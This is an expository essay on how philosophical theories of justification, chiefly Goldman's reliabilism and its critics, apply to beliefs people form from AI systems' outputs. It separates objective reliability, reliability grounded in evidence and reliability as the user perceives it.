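# Objective and subjective reliability in judging what AI systems tell us

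## Two questions about a belief that comes from a machine

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and what makes a belief a good one to hold. Much of it deals with sources of belief, such as eyesight, memory, instruments and the word of other people, and AI systems are now one of these sources. Suppose someone asks a chatbot the year of the Battle of Hastings, reads "1066", and believes it. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) uses this answer as an example and observes that people treat it like other testimony. They may check it, and they trust it more or less depending on the subject, but they do not dismiss it merely because it came from an AI system.

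The case is ordinary. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 about their use of AI. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* reports Pew's findings that about half of respondents do not use chatbots and that chatbot users mainly search for information. Some also ask for medical advice.

The person's belief raises two questions. Is this way of forming beliefs mostly right, and does the person have good reason to think so? The answer to one does not settle the other. A chatbot could give correct dates nearly every time to a user who has no idea whether it does, and a user could have good reason to rely on a system whose answers have lately become mostly wrong. Both questions are also separate from whether 1066 is the right year. It is, but a lucky guess would also have been right, and even a very good method sometimes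 produces a false belief.

### Belief, justification and process

On the most common philosophical account, summarised in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a belief is an attitude towards the truth of a proposition. Someone who believes that the battle took place in 1066 takes that proposition to be true. Dunn, in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, notes that most work on reliability treats belief as all or nothing: a person believes something, believes its negation, or withholds judgement. That makes reliability easy to count. But people also hold beliefs with more or less confidence, and a confidence of 70 per cent is neither true nor false. The relevant measure for these beliefs is calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of correct answers at that confidence.

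Justification separates a belief that someone is entitled to hold from a hunch. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, gives the example of a person who believes, for no good reason, that the number of stars in the universe is even. If the belief happens to be true, the person still does not know that the number is even.

Philosophers disagree about what was missing. Reliabilists, following Alvin Goldman, hold that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. *Evidentialism* (Feldman and Conee 1985) holds that justification depends on the quality of the believer's evidence. The standard cases in this debate are a clairvoyant who has no idea that he is one and a thinker whom a demon systematically deceives. Because the two camps also dispute what "justified" means, this report uses a neutral term and calls a belief "well-grounded" if it meets whatever conditions good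 belief turns out to require.

A belief-forming process is how someone arrives at a belief. Beddor's examples are vision, which can produce the belief that there is a dog outside the window, and memory, which can produce a belief about what one had for breakfast. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that when a computer is involved, the process should not be identified with the program, because a belief forms only after a person has looked at the screen and interpreted the output.

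Schmidt and Blatt's example comes from a project to build rescue robots for the police and civil protection. The robot's object recognition may display the label "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator could easily conclude that there is a door beyond reasonable doubt, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful with the same label. The process runs from the camera through the software to the operator's judgement, so it can be reliable for one operator and unreliable for another. Schmidt and Blatt use a separate term, "computer reliability", for how often the system's own results match the facts. Computer reliability greatly affects the reliability of the whole process, but a test of the software alone leaves out the operator's judgement.

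### How a learned system comes by its answers

A learned system is an AI system that gets its behaviour from being fitted to data, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, explain the idea with a fictional bank. Lucie applies online for a mortgage, and the bank refuses her within minutes because a system named SmartCredit has given her a very poor credit score of 550.

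SmartCredit began as a general-purpose neural network, made up of layers of small mathematical functions joined by connections of adjustable weight. Its designers trained it on a database of millions of old credit cases, each containing a person's financial, demographic and social media history and the score a human assessor had given that person. For each case, the network took in the history and output a number, and the designers' scoring method measured how far that number was from the assessor's score. The program then adjusted the weights slightly to reduce that gap before moving to the next case. With other data, the same network might have ended up predicting people's favourite films.

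Nobody at the bank wrote a rule about late card payments, and nobody can tell Lucie whether hers were the problem. The bank can show her every multiplication that led to 550, but there are far too many for a person to follow. This is usually called opacity, which means that the user, and often the expert too, does not know all the steps that mattered to the output.

A close fit to old cases proves little, since a network might reproduce the cases it trained on and fail on everything else. Developers therefore hold some cases back, run the finished system on them and count its successes. The cases people bring to the system in use may differ from those in the test, a difference called distribution shift. If SmartCredit's designers test it against the assessors' scores, a good result shows that it agrees with the assessors, not that they were right about who would repay. The assessors' mistakes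 would pass into the network without lowering its test result.

Chatbots run on large language models, networks that learn from text. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) describe two phases of training. In pre-training, the network predicts what follows the beginning of a passage, and the training algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the actual continuation more likely. In fine-tuning, people rate several answers to the same prompt, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rated highly.

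Neither phase, described this way, aims directly at truth, but that does not mean the answers are mostly false. Herrmann and Levinstein warn against inferring how a system works from the goal that shaped it, since evolution selected humans for reproductive success and humans still track the truth in some domains. Finding out how often a chatbot's answers are true requires checking them.

### What "machine-generated belief" can mean

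The phrase "machine-generated belief" can mean three things, and arguments about AI go wrong when people switch between them. It can mean a belief that a user forms based on a system's output, the output itself when treated as a claim, or a state inside the system that plays the role a belief plays in a person.

Philosophers of language dispute whether an AI system's output is a claim in the full sense. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) lists many authors who think that chatbots make assertions. One of their arguments is that if an announcement over an airport loudspeaker is an assertion when an employee makes it, it should also be one when a computer produces the same words for the same purpose and passengers learn the same thing from them. Almotahari denies that chatbots make assertions, because he holds that asserting is a cooperative act that requires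 a certain respect for the listener, and that present-day models are incapable of that respect.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, reach the same conclusion by a different argument. They hold that assertion requires outputs with a descriptive function and a speaker whom others can sanction. They argue that models fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first requirement but not the second. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds weighty considerations on both sides.

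Little of this affects whether people can learn from the output. Almotahari suggests in a footnote that language models might be like reliable clocks, which he calls indicators rather than informants. People can learn the time from a clock even though it asserts nothing.

Doubts about internal states are more fundamental. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) sets out the usual objection that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users or prompts, which makes it hard to infer any stable internal state from its output, and that the model may only be a "stochastic parrot" that recombines text. Other sceptics argue that a system that fundamentally only predicts sequences does not know anything. Schmidt and Blatt are also sceptical, given the current state of the technology.

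Herrmann and Levinstein, by contrast, propose looking inside the network for a representation that separates true sentences from false ones and helps determine the output. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both internal representations and dispositions to act.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on the complaint about inconsistency. Smolin and Wilder gave language models 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some requests asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number for each case, a supposed degree of belief, from a model's answers to some of the requests, and used it to predict the remaining answers on cases held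 out from the fitting.

For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, but they did much worse for weaker models. This is fair evidence that attributing beliefs to strong models helps to predict their output, at least in decision problems of this kind. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether there is more to having a belief than being predictable in this way. A model could also give perfectly coherent answers about a patient's kidneys that are wrong, so consistency does not establish accuracy.

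The two questions about the person who asked for a date don't require us to settle any of this, because they are about her belief, and nobody doubts that she has one.

### Reliability in fact, on the evidence, and in the user's eyes

Objective reliability is how often a process produces, or would produce, true beliefs over a stated range of cases, whether or not anyone knows that rate. If people ask a chatbot for the dates of famous battles and believe its answers, and 97 out of 100 of those beliefs are true, the objective reliability of that process for those questions is 0.97. It may be far lower for dates in the history of a small village, so a reliability figure needs to include the range of cases it covers.

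The figure a process must reach to count as reliable is less definite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts it somewhere well above one half but short of certainty, and otherwise leaves it vague, like the everyday notion of justification.

Subjective reliability is the reliability that an agent's evidence gives her good grounds to attribute to a process. Those grounds can include test results, a track record or the word of a competent inspector. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes such indicators as defeasible evidence, which later evidence can overturn. A test score of 97 per cent, for example, is evidence of how reliable a system is in use, but its actual reliability may differ.

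Expected reliability expresses subjective reliability as a single number. One takes each value that the objective reliability might have, weights it by how probable the evidence makes it, and adds up:

expected reliability = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the possible values and p₁, p₂ and so on their probabilities. Suppose a user's evidence leaves only two possibilities open for some kind of question: with probability 0.6 the process is right 95 per cent of the time, and with probability 0.4 it is right 70 per cent of the time. The expected reliability is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.85. The user can be sure, as it happens, that the objective reliability is not 0.85. It is one of the two values, and she does not know which.

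"Subjective" here means relative to the agent's evidence, so an agent cannot raise the subjective reliability of a process just by liking it more. Perceived reliability is how reliable a user takes the process to be, with or without good grounds. Suppose two people both think a chatbot is right 95 per cent of the time. One has checked several hundred of its answers against an encyclopaedia, and the other likes its prose. Perceived reliability is the same for both, but only the first has grounds for the figure.

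People can overestimate or underestimate how reliable an AI system is. Schmidt and Blatt cite psychological research by Steyvers and Kumar, who found that users often have an incomplete or distorted picture of AI systems, which helps to explain why people defer too much to machines or are unreasonably averse to them. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that persuasive output makes it easier to mistake fluency for reliability.

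Pew Research Center found that many Americans who get news from chatbots are unsure what is true, and that about half at least sometimes come across news there that they think is inaccurate. Experiments have found sizeable gaps between users' confidence and the accuracy of what they read.

### The four combinations

We can ask whether a process is reliable and whether the person using it has good reason to think it is. If we simplify by treating both as yes-or-no questions, there are four combinations. The facts about reliability in each example are stipulated.

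| | **Good grounds to think the process reliable** | **No good grounds** |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable** | *Everyday:* A woman with good eyesight sees a dog a few metres away in daylight. *AI:* A trained police officer reads a robot's certified radiation map in a building where every source is a solid object, the situation for which the designers built it. | *Everyday:* A man picks a thermometer from a box of old ones, most of them broken, and believes its reading. His happens to be accurate. *AI:* A walker identifies birds with an app of unknown origin that has no published tests. It is nearly always right. |
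| **Unreliable** | *Everyday:* A commuter goes by a station clock that kept perfect time for years and stopped last night. *AI:* A loan officer relies on a scoring system that did well on held-out cases. The applicants have changed since then, and most of its new scores are wrong. | *Everyday:* A gambler believes that his number will come up because he badly wants it to. *AI:* A student accepts a chatbot's account of an obscure lawsuit because it reads well. On such lawsuits the chatbot is mostly wrong. |

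The table has no row or column for perceived reliability. Whether the walker is convinced that the app is excellent or half suspects it of guessing, she has no good grounds, and the app is nearly always right.

The table classifies a person's way of forming beliefs in certain circumstances, not software as such. Schmidt and Blatt mention that the robot's radiation map works for radiation from solid objects, while in a contaminated laboratory radiation may come from sources that are not solid. If the police officer takes the map into such a laboratory and reads it as he did before, his beliefs about where the radiation is will be much less likely to be true.

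If the officer learned about the limitation in training, he has what philosophers call a defeater, which is evidence that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. He should then stop relying on the map in that room. If his instructors didn't mention the limitation and he has only the certificate to go by, he still has grounds for trusting the map and is in the same position as the commuter under the stopped clock.

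## Why philosophers separated reliability from having reasons

The man who took an accurate thermometer from a box of broken ones has no reason to trust it, even though it is reliable. The commuter has good reason to trust the clock, which has stopped. Whether either man's belief is justified depends on what justification requires. Historically, many philosophers looked for the answer in the believer's own mind, an approach Beddor calls internalist. Descartes, for example, kept only the beliefs he could find no grounds to doubt when he reflected on them. On such a view, the man with the thermometer has little justification for trusting it. In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed a theory on which the man's own reflection need not settle whether his belief is justified.

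### Goldman's principle

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) wanted to say when a belief is justified without using terms for evaluating beliefs, such as "has good grounds" or "has reason to believe". He allowed terms like "believes", "true" and "causes".

Goldman first looked at older proposals and found that they failed because they ignored how a person came to hold a belief. One of them counts a belief as justified if it could not be false. Goldman imagines Nelson, who believes a very complex mathematical truth because of utterly confused reasoning. Mathematical truths are necessary, so Nelson's belief could not have been false, yet nobody would call it justified.

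A theory of justification therefore has to look at what causes beliefs. Goldman observes that bad ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, often produce error, while good ways, such as perception, memory and good reasoning, mostly produce truth. Degrees of justification follow the same pattern. Someone who had a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified in believing that he saw one than someone who glimpsed it from far away, and beliefs formed from distant glimpses are more often wrong. So Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process caused it, where "reliable" means objectively reliable.

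Inference needs a clause of its own, because even perfect reasoning yields falsehoods when someone applies it to false premises. Goldman calls a process conditionally reliable if enough of its output beliefs are true when its input beliefs are true. The theory then has two parts:

- If a belief comes from a reliable process that takes no other beliefs as input, it is justified.
- If a belief comes from a conditionally reliable process that works on other beliefs, and those beliefs are themselves justified, it is justified too.

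Nothing else is justified. A belief inherits its standing from its history, which runs back through earlier inferences to something like perception.

Goldman admits in a note that small risks can add up along such a history. Suppose each step in a chain of reasoning gives a true result 95 per cent of the time when its input is true, and the errors are independent. After 14 steps, the chance that every step has given a true result is 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49, but the conclusion is still justified under the two clauses. Goldman replies that he is describing the ordinary concept of justification, which people formed without noticing this problem.

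Goldman explains the need for a clause about defeat with the case of Jones, whose parents tell him that he had amnesia when he was seven and later developed false memories of that year. His parents made this up, and his memories are genuine. Jones has excellent reason to trust his parents, but he keeps believing what he remembers. Although a reliable process produced his beliefs, they don't seem justified. Goldman thinks this is because Jones failed to use evidence he already had. He therefore adds the condition that the believer must have no other reliable process available that would have led him to give up the belief if he had used it as well. Available processes, for Goldman, include recalling evidence and thinking through its implications, but not going out to find more.

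The condition needs a small correction. Beddor imagines Harry, who sees a tree in good light. Harry is very good at predicting what the philosopher Peter Unger, in his sceptical phase of 1975, would advise anyone to believe, and he admires Unger so much that he would follow the advice. If Harry made the prediction, he would stop believing that there is a tree. But he has no reason to make it, and merely being able to do so does not make his belief unjustified.

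### What the principle leaves out

Goldman notes that people commonly assume a person with a justified belief knows it is justified and can explain why. He deliberately does not rely on this assumption. On his theory, the believer need not even have anything that could be called a justification.

Goldman separated reliability from having reasons partly because people forget where they learned things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a later example of his in which Sally reads about the health benefits of broccoli in a newspaper's science section. A year later, she still believes in them but has forgotten where she learned of them, so she could offer little evidence if asked. Her belief still seems justified, but it would seem much less so if she had got it from an untrustworthy paper, even though she can't recall the source in either case. Another reason is that animals and young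 children appear to have justified beliefs, although they have no views about where their beliefs come from.

Goldman acknowledges a drawback of this freedom in *The Internalist Conception of Justification*. His theory appraises beliefs that people already hold. It is not a rule for deciding what to believe, and a person may be unable to apply it to her own case.

### Norman and Truetemp

Laurence BonJour published the best-known objection in 1980. In his example, Norman is a clairvoyant whose hunches are always right. He has never checked them and has no evidence for or against having such a power. One day he gets a hunch that the US president is in New York, and he believes it.

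Beddor sets out BonJour's argument that Norman's belief is not justified. If Norman believes that he is clairvoyant, he has no reason for that belief, so it cannot support another one. If he does not believe it, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, and he ought to treat the thought as an unfounded hunch and drop it. In both cases BonJour considers him irrational and irresponsible. BonJour is arguing against the premise that reliability is sufficient for justification.

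Some of the unease about Norman may come from the bad reputation of clairvoyance. Keith Lehrer's example of Mr Truetemp avoids this problem by using a device instead. In Beddor's version, a surgeon secretly implants in Truetemp a very accurate thermometer and a small computer that produces thoughts about the temperature. After leaving the hospital, Truetemp is struck by the thought that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, and he believes it without checking. The device works by ordinary physics and makes no mistakes, but Truetemp doesn't know it exists and has no reason to think he can tell the temperature to half a degree.

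One reply explains how people judge justification rather than what justification is. According to approved-list reliabilism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Goldman's later work, people first form opinions about which belief-forming processes are reliable in the actual world. They keep something like a mental list of good processes and another of bad ones. When they hear about Norman, they notice that his hunches resemble extrasensory perception, which is on the bad list, so they call his belief unjustified even though his power works in the story.

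This is a plausible account of the reaction to Norman, but it changes the subject somewhat, because the verdict now depends on how reliable the method seems to the person judging the believer, not to the believer. People who had grown up among successful clairvoyants would have different lists and would presumably judge Norman's belief justified. The theory explains why we judge it unjustified, but doesn't show that we are right to. Its implications for Truetemp are less clear, since nobody has an opinion about devices like his.

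Jack Lyons instead adds a condition to reliability. To be justified, a belief that does not rest on inference must also come from what he calls a primal system, a cognitive system whose workings we cannot introspect as a train of reasoning and which develops through both learning and innate constraints. Eyesight is a primal system, but a secret implant is not. Lyons thinks the story of Norman also leads readers to imagine that a recent accident, such as exposure to radioactive waste, gave him his clairvoyance. He contrasts Norman with Nyrmoon, an alien whose species evolved clairvoyance as a normal sense, and considers Nyrmoon's beliefs justified.

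Beddor doubts that origins can matter this much. He imagines a cousin of Nyrmoon who was born without the power but acquired an even better one an hour later from radioactive waste. It seems odd to say that Nyrmoon's beliefs are justified and the cousin's are not.

The reply Beddor finds most attractive comes from Goldman, who argued in 1986 that Norman has evidence that he is not clairvoyant. If he were, he would surely have noticed by now that beliefs he could not explain kept turning out true, and he has not. Presumably he also has no evidence that other people have such powers. Truetemp is in a similar position, because he has every reason to think that he is an ordinary human being and that ordinary human beings cannot sense temperature to within half a degree.

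If this is right, Norman and Truetemp go wrong by ignoring evidence against their hunches, which is different from lacking evidence for them. Only the second fault would show that justification requires positive grounds. To separate the two, Beddor describes Baby Norman, an infant clairvoyant who lies in his crib and correctly believes that his father is in the kitchen. He has not had time to notice that his power leaves no traces in his experience. Beddor is inclined to call the baby's belief justified, though others feel that it is still worse than the beliefs he forms by looking. The case is too strange for anyone's intuition about it to count for much, but it does show that BonJour's example alone does not establish that justification requires positive grounds.

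### The new evil demon

Stewart Cohen and others raised another objection, from the opposite direction, in the mid-1980s. Philosophers call it the new evil demon problem, after the demon Descartes imagined. In Beddor's version, Renée's life seems ordinary to her. She seems to pick up her coffee and walk her dog, but a demon produces all her experiences, and there is no coffee or dog. Her perception is thoroughly unreliable, as is everyone else's in her world.

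Most people who hear the story feel that Renée is justified in believing there is a cup in front of her. Her experience is exactly like that of someone really holding one, and she reasons from it just as well. The story is an objection to the premise that reliability is necessary for justification.

According to approved-list reliabilism, we call Renée's beliefs justified even after learning that perception fails in her world because perception is on everyone's list of good processes. The same mechanism explains the usual verdicts on both Norman and Renée, which few other replies do.

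Indexical reliabilism gets a similar result while still requiring actual reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the version Juan Comesaña proposed in 2002, following a suggestion by Ernest Sosa. In this version, "Renée's belief is justified" can mean that her way of forming beliefs is reliable in our world, which is true, or that it is reliable in hers, which is false. People who feel that she is justified have the first meaning in mind.

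Beddor raises a difficulty for a closely related view, on which the relevant reliability is always reliability in the world of whoever is making the judgement. Suppose the demon declares that our perceptual beliefs are unjustified. The view implies that he is right, because perception is unreliable in his world. A defender can reply that we always assess such statements from our own world, and Beddor leaves open how serious the problem is.

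The move helps less with Truetemp. Nobody in our world has ever had a device like his, so it has no track record here. If we look at the most similar worlds where people do have one, it works perfectly, and the theory still counts his belief as justified.

Some philosophers deny that Renée is justified. Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is what she knows. On this view, Renée has worse evidence than someone who is really holding a cup because she knows much less, however similar things seem from the inside. Philosophers who deny that she is justified usually add that she is blameless. Beddor compares her to a driver whose speedometer has just broken without his noticing. It shows 59 miles an hour when he is doing 61 in a 60 zone, so he has broken the speed limit but has a perfect excuse.

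The comparison shows that breaking a rule is different from deserving blame, but it may not capture everything good about Renée's position. Beddor asks what she ought to believe instead when it seems to her that she is sipping coffee. It would be strange for her to believe that she is not, and hardly better to suspend judgement. She seems to be believing as she should, not merely to have an excuse for her belief.

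### Strong and weak justification

Goldman thought the conflicting intuitions showed that "justified" has two meanings, and he distinguished them in a 1988 paper. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* describes a similar split among philosophers. Some think a belief's justification depends on how likely it is to be true, and others think it depends on whether the person holds it responsibly.

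In *Reliabilism*, Mattey explains Goldman's leading example. A member of a pre-scientific culture makes a prediction by a method such as astrology. His society approves of the method, he has never heard of probability or experiments, and he is in no position to find its flaws. We are inclined to call his belief unjustified because the method is bad, but also to call it justified because nobody could expect him to know better.

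Strong justification requires a well-formed belief, which means that the method is reliable, the believer acquired it in a reliable way, and nothing in his own state of mind undermines the belief. The astrologer's follower does not have such a belief. Goldman calls a belief weakly justified if it is ill-formed but blameless. A belief qualifies if the method is unreliable but the believer does not think so, has no reliable way of telling that it is unreliable, and would not reach that conclusion by using any process he takes to be reliable.

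Goldman argues that counting how many predictions come true might not help the follower, because the astrologers may have a way of explaining away every failure that he is not equipped to expose. Goldman concedes that it is vague how hard someone must look before he counts as having no way of telling. Allowing for that vagueness, Renée is weakly justified, since nothing available to her would reveal the demon, but she is not strongly justified.

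Apart from the unreliability itself, the conditions for weak justification only list things that must be absent, so Mattey calls the notion purely negative. The follower of astrology does have some positive support, the approval of a society he has reason to trust, but the conditions do not require it. Suppose that Baby Norman's hunches about his father were mostly wrong, but he does not think them unreliable, cannot tell that they are, and trusts nothing that would reveal it. He is blameless, even though he has no evidence that his hunches are worth believing.

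The baby is merely blameless, but the commuter under the stopped clock has past experience of the clock that supports a high estimate of its reliability. Subjective reliability goes with good grounds for trusting a source, so it requires more than weak justification. Goldman's distinction therefore does not match the one between objective and subjective reliability, though it seems to at first.

A single notion of justification probably cannot satisfy both intuitions. *Riggs on strong justification* discusses Riggs's argument against Goldman that a theory which ties justification to truth cannot also meet the demand that people believe responsibly. Goldman accepts that luck plays some part in strong justification, since nobody chooses to live in a world without demons, but he points out that luck affects other evaluations too. For example, people hold a reckless driver who hits a child more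 accountable than an equally reckless driver who does not.

### Must one have grounds for the grounds?

An obvious response to BonJour's complaint about Norman is to require that the believer also be justified in thinking his source reliable, but this rule would leave no one justified in believing anything. The belief that a source is reliable also comes from a source. If Norman needs a justified belief that his clairvoyance works, he also needs a justified belief that whatever persuaded him of this works, and so on without end, and nobody has an endless series of such beliefs.

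Goldman rejects the repair and then tries two weaker versions. The first requires only that the believer think the source is reliable. This is not enough, since Jones could stubbornly think so despite everything his parents tell him. The second requires that the belief about the source itself come from a reliable process. This stops the regress, but it excludes animals and young children. It also leaves unexplained why reliability should be enough for the belief about the source when it was not enough for the belief about the president.

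William Alston thought that the demand for grounds of this kind confuses two levels: being justified, which is a state a person is in, and showing that one is justified, which is something a person does. A woman who sees a dog in daylight may be justified in believing that it is there even if she could not defend her eyesight against a sceptic. Philosophers may suppose that a belief without a defence has no justification because they spend much of their time defending claims. Alston himself took a middle position, requiring the believer to have access to the ground of her belief, such as her experience of the dog, but not to the fact that it is a good ground.

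Internalists can accept the distinction and reply that it misses their objection, which is that nothing available to Norman, in his head or elsewhere, supports his belief. They do not require him to win an argument. Evidentialists such as Feldman and Conee can say that the woman's experience supports her belief directly. She needs no further belief about how good such experiences are as evidence, so the regress never starts.

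Coherentists instead hold that a person's beliefs, including her estimate of her own reliability, support one another as parts of a system. Mattey says the need for such an estimate is one of the main motives for coherentism.

The evidentialist answer faces a dilemma that Michael Bergmann has raised against internalism. If the woman must also see that her experience bears on whether there is a dog, she needs a further insight, which restarts the regress. If having the experience is enough, her belief may still be no better than a hunch as far as she can tell, which was BonJour's objection in Norman's case.

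There is also the question of why an experience should support the ordinary belief and not a sceptical alternative. Beddor points out that the appearance of a chair makes it more probable that there is a chair, but it also makes it more probable that a demon is producing the illusion of one. Bayes's theorem shows how little the appearance does to decide between them:

P(chair | appearance) / P(demon | appearance) = [P(appearance | chair) / P(appearance | demon)] × [P(chair) / P(demon)]

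The appearance is almost certain under both hypotheses, so the first ratio on the right is about 1, and the odds after looking are about the same as before. If the chair is a thousand times more probable than the demon after looking, that is because it was already that much more probable before the experience.

A reliabilist doesn't have this problem, because the woman's belief is justified if her senses are in fact reliable. This won't convince a sceptic, but it does show how justified belief is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites James van Cleve's argument that theories which always require prior justification for trusting a source lead to widespread scepticism. Dropping that requirement risks bootstrapping, in which a source is used to confirm its own reliability. The regress shows that the demand for grounds has to stop somewhere, but it doesn't show that the demand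 is unreasonable for thermometers, clocks and witnesses, which people can check by means they already trust.

### Asking for both

Sosa keeps both demands and assigns them to different grades of knowledge. His basic notion is competence, a disposition to reach the truth when one tries. A belief is apt if it is correct because the believer exercised a competence, much as an archer's shot may hit the target because of her skill rather than a lucky gust. Sosa calls apt belief animal knowledge. Reflective knowledge also requires an apt belief that the first belief is apt.

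The woman who simply sees the dog has animal knowledge. If she also has a competent grasp of how well she sees in this light, she has reflective knowledge. Someone like Norman could have at most animal knowledge, so this view partly agrees with BonJour. The regress does not return, because her belief about her own competence only has to be apt and doesn't need a third belief to support it.

Sosa's theory still has some of reliabilism's difficulties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a competence for forming beliefs in a particular way looks very much like a reliable process. Sosa must then address the generality problem, the question of how broadly or narrowly to describe that process. His account is also mainly about knowledge, and it does not settle what makes a false belief justified.

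Other philosophers combine reliabilism with evidentialism in a single theory of justification. Beddor uses a story about Hercule Poirot to show why having evidence is not enough for justification. All the clues indicate that the groundskeeper murdered the duchess, and Poirot believes that he did, but because of a ouija board rather than the clues. *Two Legacies of Goldman's Epistemology* cites a case of John Turri's to show that even basing a belief on good evidence can fall short, since someone can draw the right conclusion from the right evidence by a bad rule of inference. How a person gets from evidence to belief therefore matters too, and reliability is a natural measure of it.

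Comesaña's hybrid requires a reliable process that starts from evidence the believer has. Comesaña says Norman has none, because the belief just pops into his head. Beddor replies by changing the story so that each of Norman's hunches comes with an image in his mind or a ringing in his ears. Norman can now base his belief on an experience that is a perfect sign of where the president is. He still doesn't seem justified, because he has no idea what the experience is a sign of.

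Comesaña's own example has the same structure. A medical student sees a set of symptoms that only one disease can cause, but he has never studied the connection. The symptoms are a sure sign of the disease but give him no reason to believe the patient has it. In response, Comesaña now measures support by a kind of probability that he does not explain in terms of how often anything is true. Beddor thinks this gives up Goldman's original aim of explaining justification without evaluative terms.

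A two-component theory says that a belief is justified only if a reliable process produced it and the person's total evidence supports it. It handles defeat well. In Beddor's example, Dina sees a red sculpture at an exhibition, and Steph, a member of staff, tells her that it is a white sculpture under disguised red lights. Steph is mistaken, but if Dina ignores her and still believes the sculpture is red, that belief is no longer justified, because her total evidence no longer supports it. Beddor objects that the theory combines two requirements without explaining why justification should need both.

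Beddor's own proposal explains evidence in terms of reliability. A state of mind gives someone a provisional reason for a belief if a reliable process available to her would lead from that state to the belief. Seeing the sculpture gives Dina a reason to believe that it is red, and hearing Steph gives her a reason to distrust what she sees. Suppose Cora, the curator, then tells her that Steph is thinking of another exhibit. Goldman's clause for defeat gives the wrong result here, because believing Steph is still a generally reliable process that Dina could use. Beddor instead uses a procedure from John Pollock. Every reason is "in" at level 0. At each later level, a reason is in unless a reason that was in at the previous level defeats it.

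| Reason | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina sees a red sculpture | in | out | in |
| Steph says that the lights are red | in | out | out |
| Cora says that Steph is mistaken | in | in | in |

Dina's belief is justified because the reason on which she bases it is in at every level from some level onwards. Norman's belief is not justified, because his clairvoyance gives him only a provisional reason. The signs that he has no such power defeat that reason, and nothing defeats those signs.

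For degrees of confidence, Beddor replaces truth with accuracy, which is how close a person's confidence comes to 1 if the proposition is true and to 0 if it is false. He draws on a theorem by R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew about conditionalising, which means setting one's new confidence in a proposition to the probability one previously gave it, assuming the evidence that has now come in. For any plan that breaks this rule, some plan that follows it is more accurate however the world turns out. If so, ignoring evidence makes a person's way of forming opinions less reliable than it could be, and the evidential requirement follows from the demand for reliability. However, the theorem applies to the sum of a person's accuracy before and after the evidence arrives. Beddor grants that the guarantee disappears if only the accuracy afterwards counts.

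Beddor describes his attitude to reliabilism as cautious optimism, and his version explains why evidence matters to someone who cares about truth. It requires less of the believer than BonJour did, since Dina needs no view about how good her eyesight is as long as there is no undefeated evidence against it. Beddor acknowledges that hybrids requiring both reliability and evidence do not by themselves help Renée, because her evidence is as good as anyone's and her perception still fails. To count her as justified, they would have to measure the reliability of her perception outside the world where she uses it.

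## What it means for a learned system to be reliable

Renée's perception is reliable in our world and unreliable in hers, so the verdict on it depends on which cases one counts. The same question arises for AI systems without any demons. Expressed as a probability, objective reliability is the chance of a correct result on a case from the stated range. If the range contains several kinds of case, one works it out like this:

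reliability = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of cases of each kind, and c₁, c₂ and so on are the probabilities of a correct result on each kind. Suppose a chatbot answers 99 per cent of questions about famous battles correctly but only 60 per cent of questions about village history. Its reliability is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60, or about 0.95, for someone who asks nine questions about battles for every one about villages. The same chatbot has a reliability of about 0.64 for a local historian who asks nine questions about villages for every one about battles.

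The formula resembles the one for expected reliability, but its weights are facts about how often each kind of case comes up rather than probabilities on someone's evidence.

### Track record and propensity

The probability that a process gives a correct result can mean two things. On the frequency reading, it is the share of the process's actual uses that give correct results. On the propensity reading, it is the share that would be correct if people used the process on suitable cases, whether or not they ever do. Goldman thought the everyday notion of justification was vague between the two. Alston (1995), in *How to Think about Reliability*, replied that he could not see how anyone could take reliability to be an actual frequency.

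Alston points out that a new thermometer may be perfectly reliable before anyone has used it, and an atlas may be too, even if nobody ever opens it. Similarly, a rubber band is elastic even if nobody stretches it. Counting successes is the most direct way to find out how reliable something is, but the count is only evidence of its reliability.

The propensity reading suits learned systems well because, once training has ended, the weights largely determine how a system would respond to new cases. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of being right on each case, and a hospital uses it ten times and then abandons it. The chance that all ten results are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If that happens, the system counts as perfectly reliable on the frequency reading, even though it had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong on each case.

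Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, also prefers the propensity reading in *Beyond transparency* (2025), though he thinks the choice makes little difference for his purposes there. He and Nico Formanek earlier adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019), which leaves both readings open. Over a long run of similar cases, the two readings will usually give nearly the same measure of reliability. The difference matters most for systems that are new or little used.

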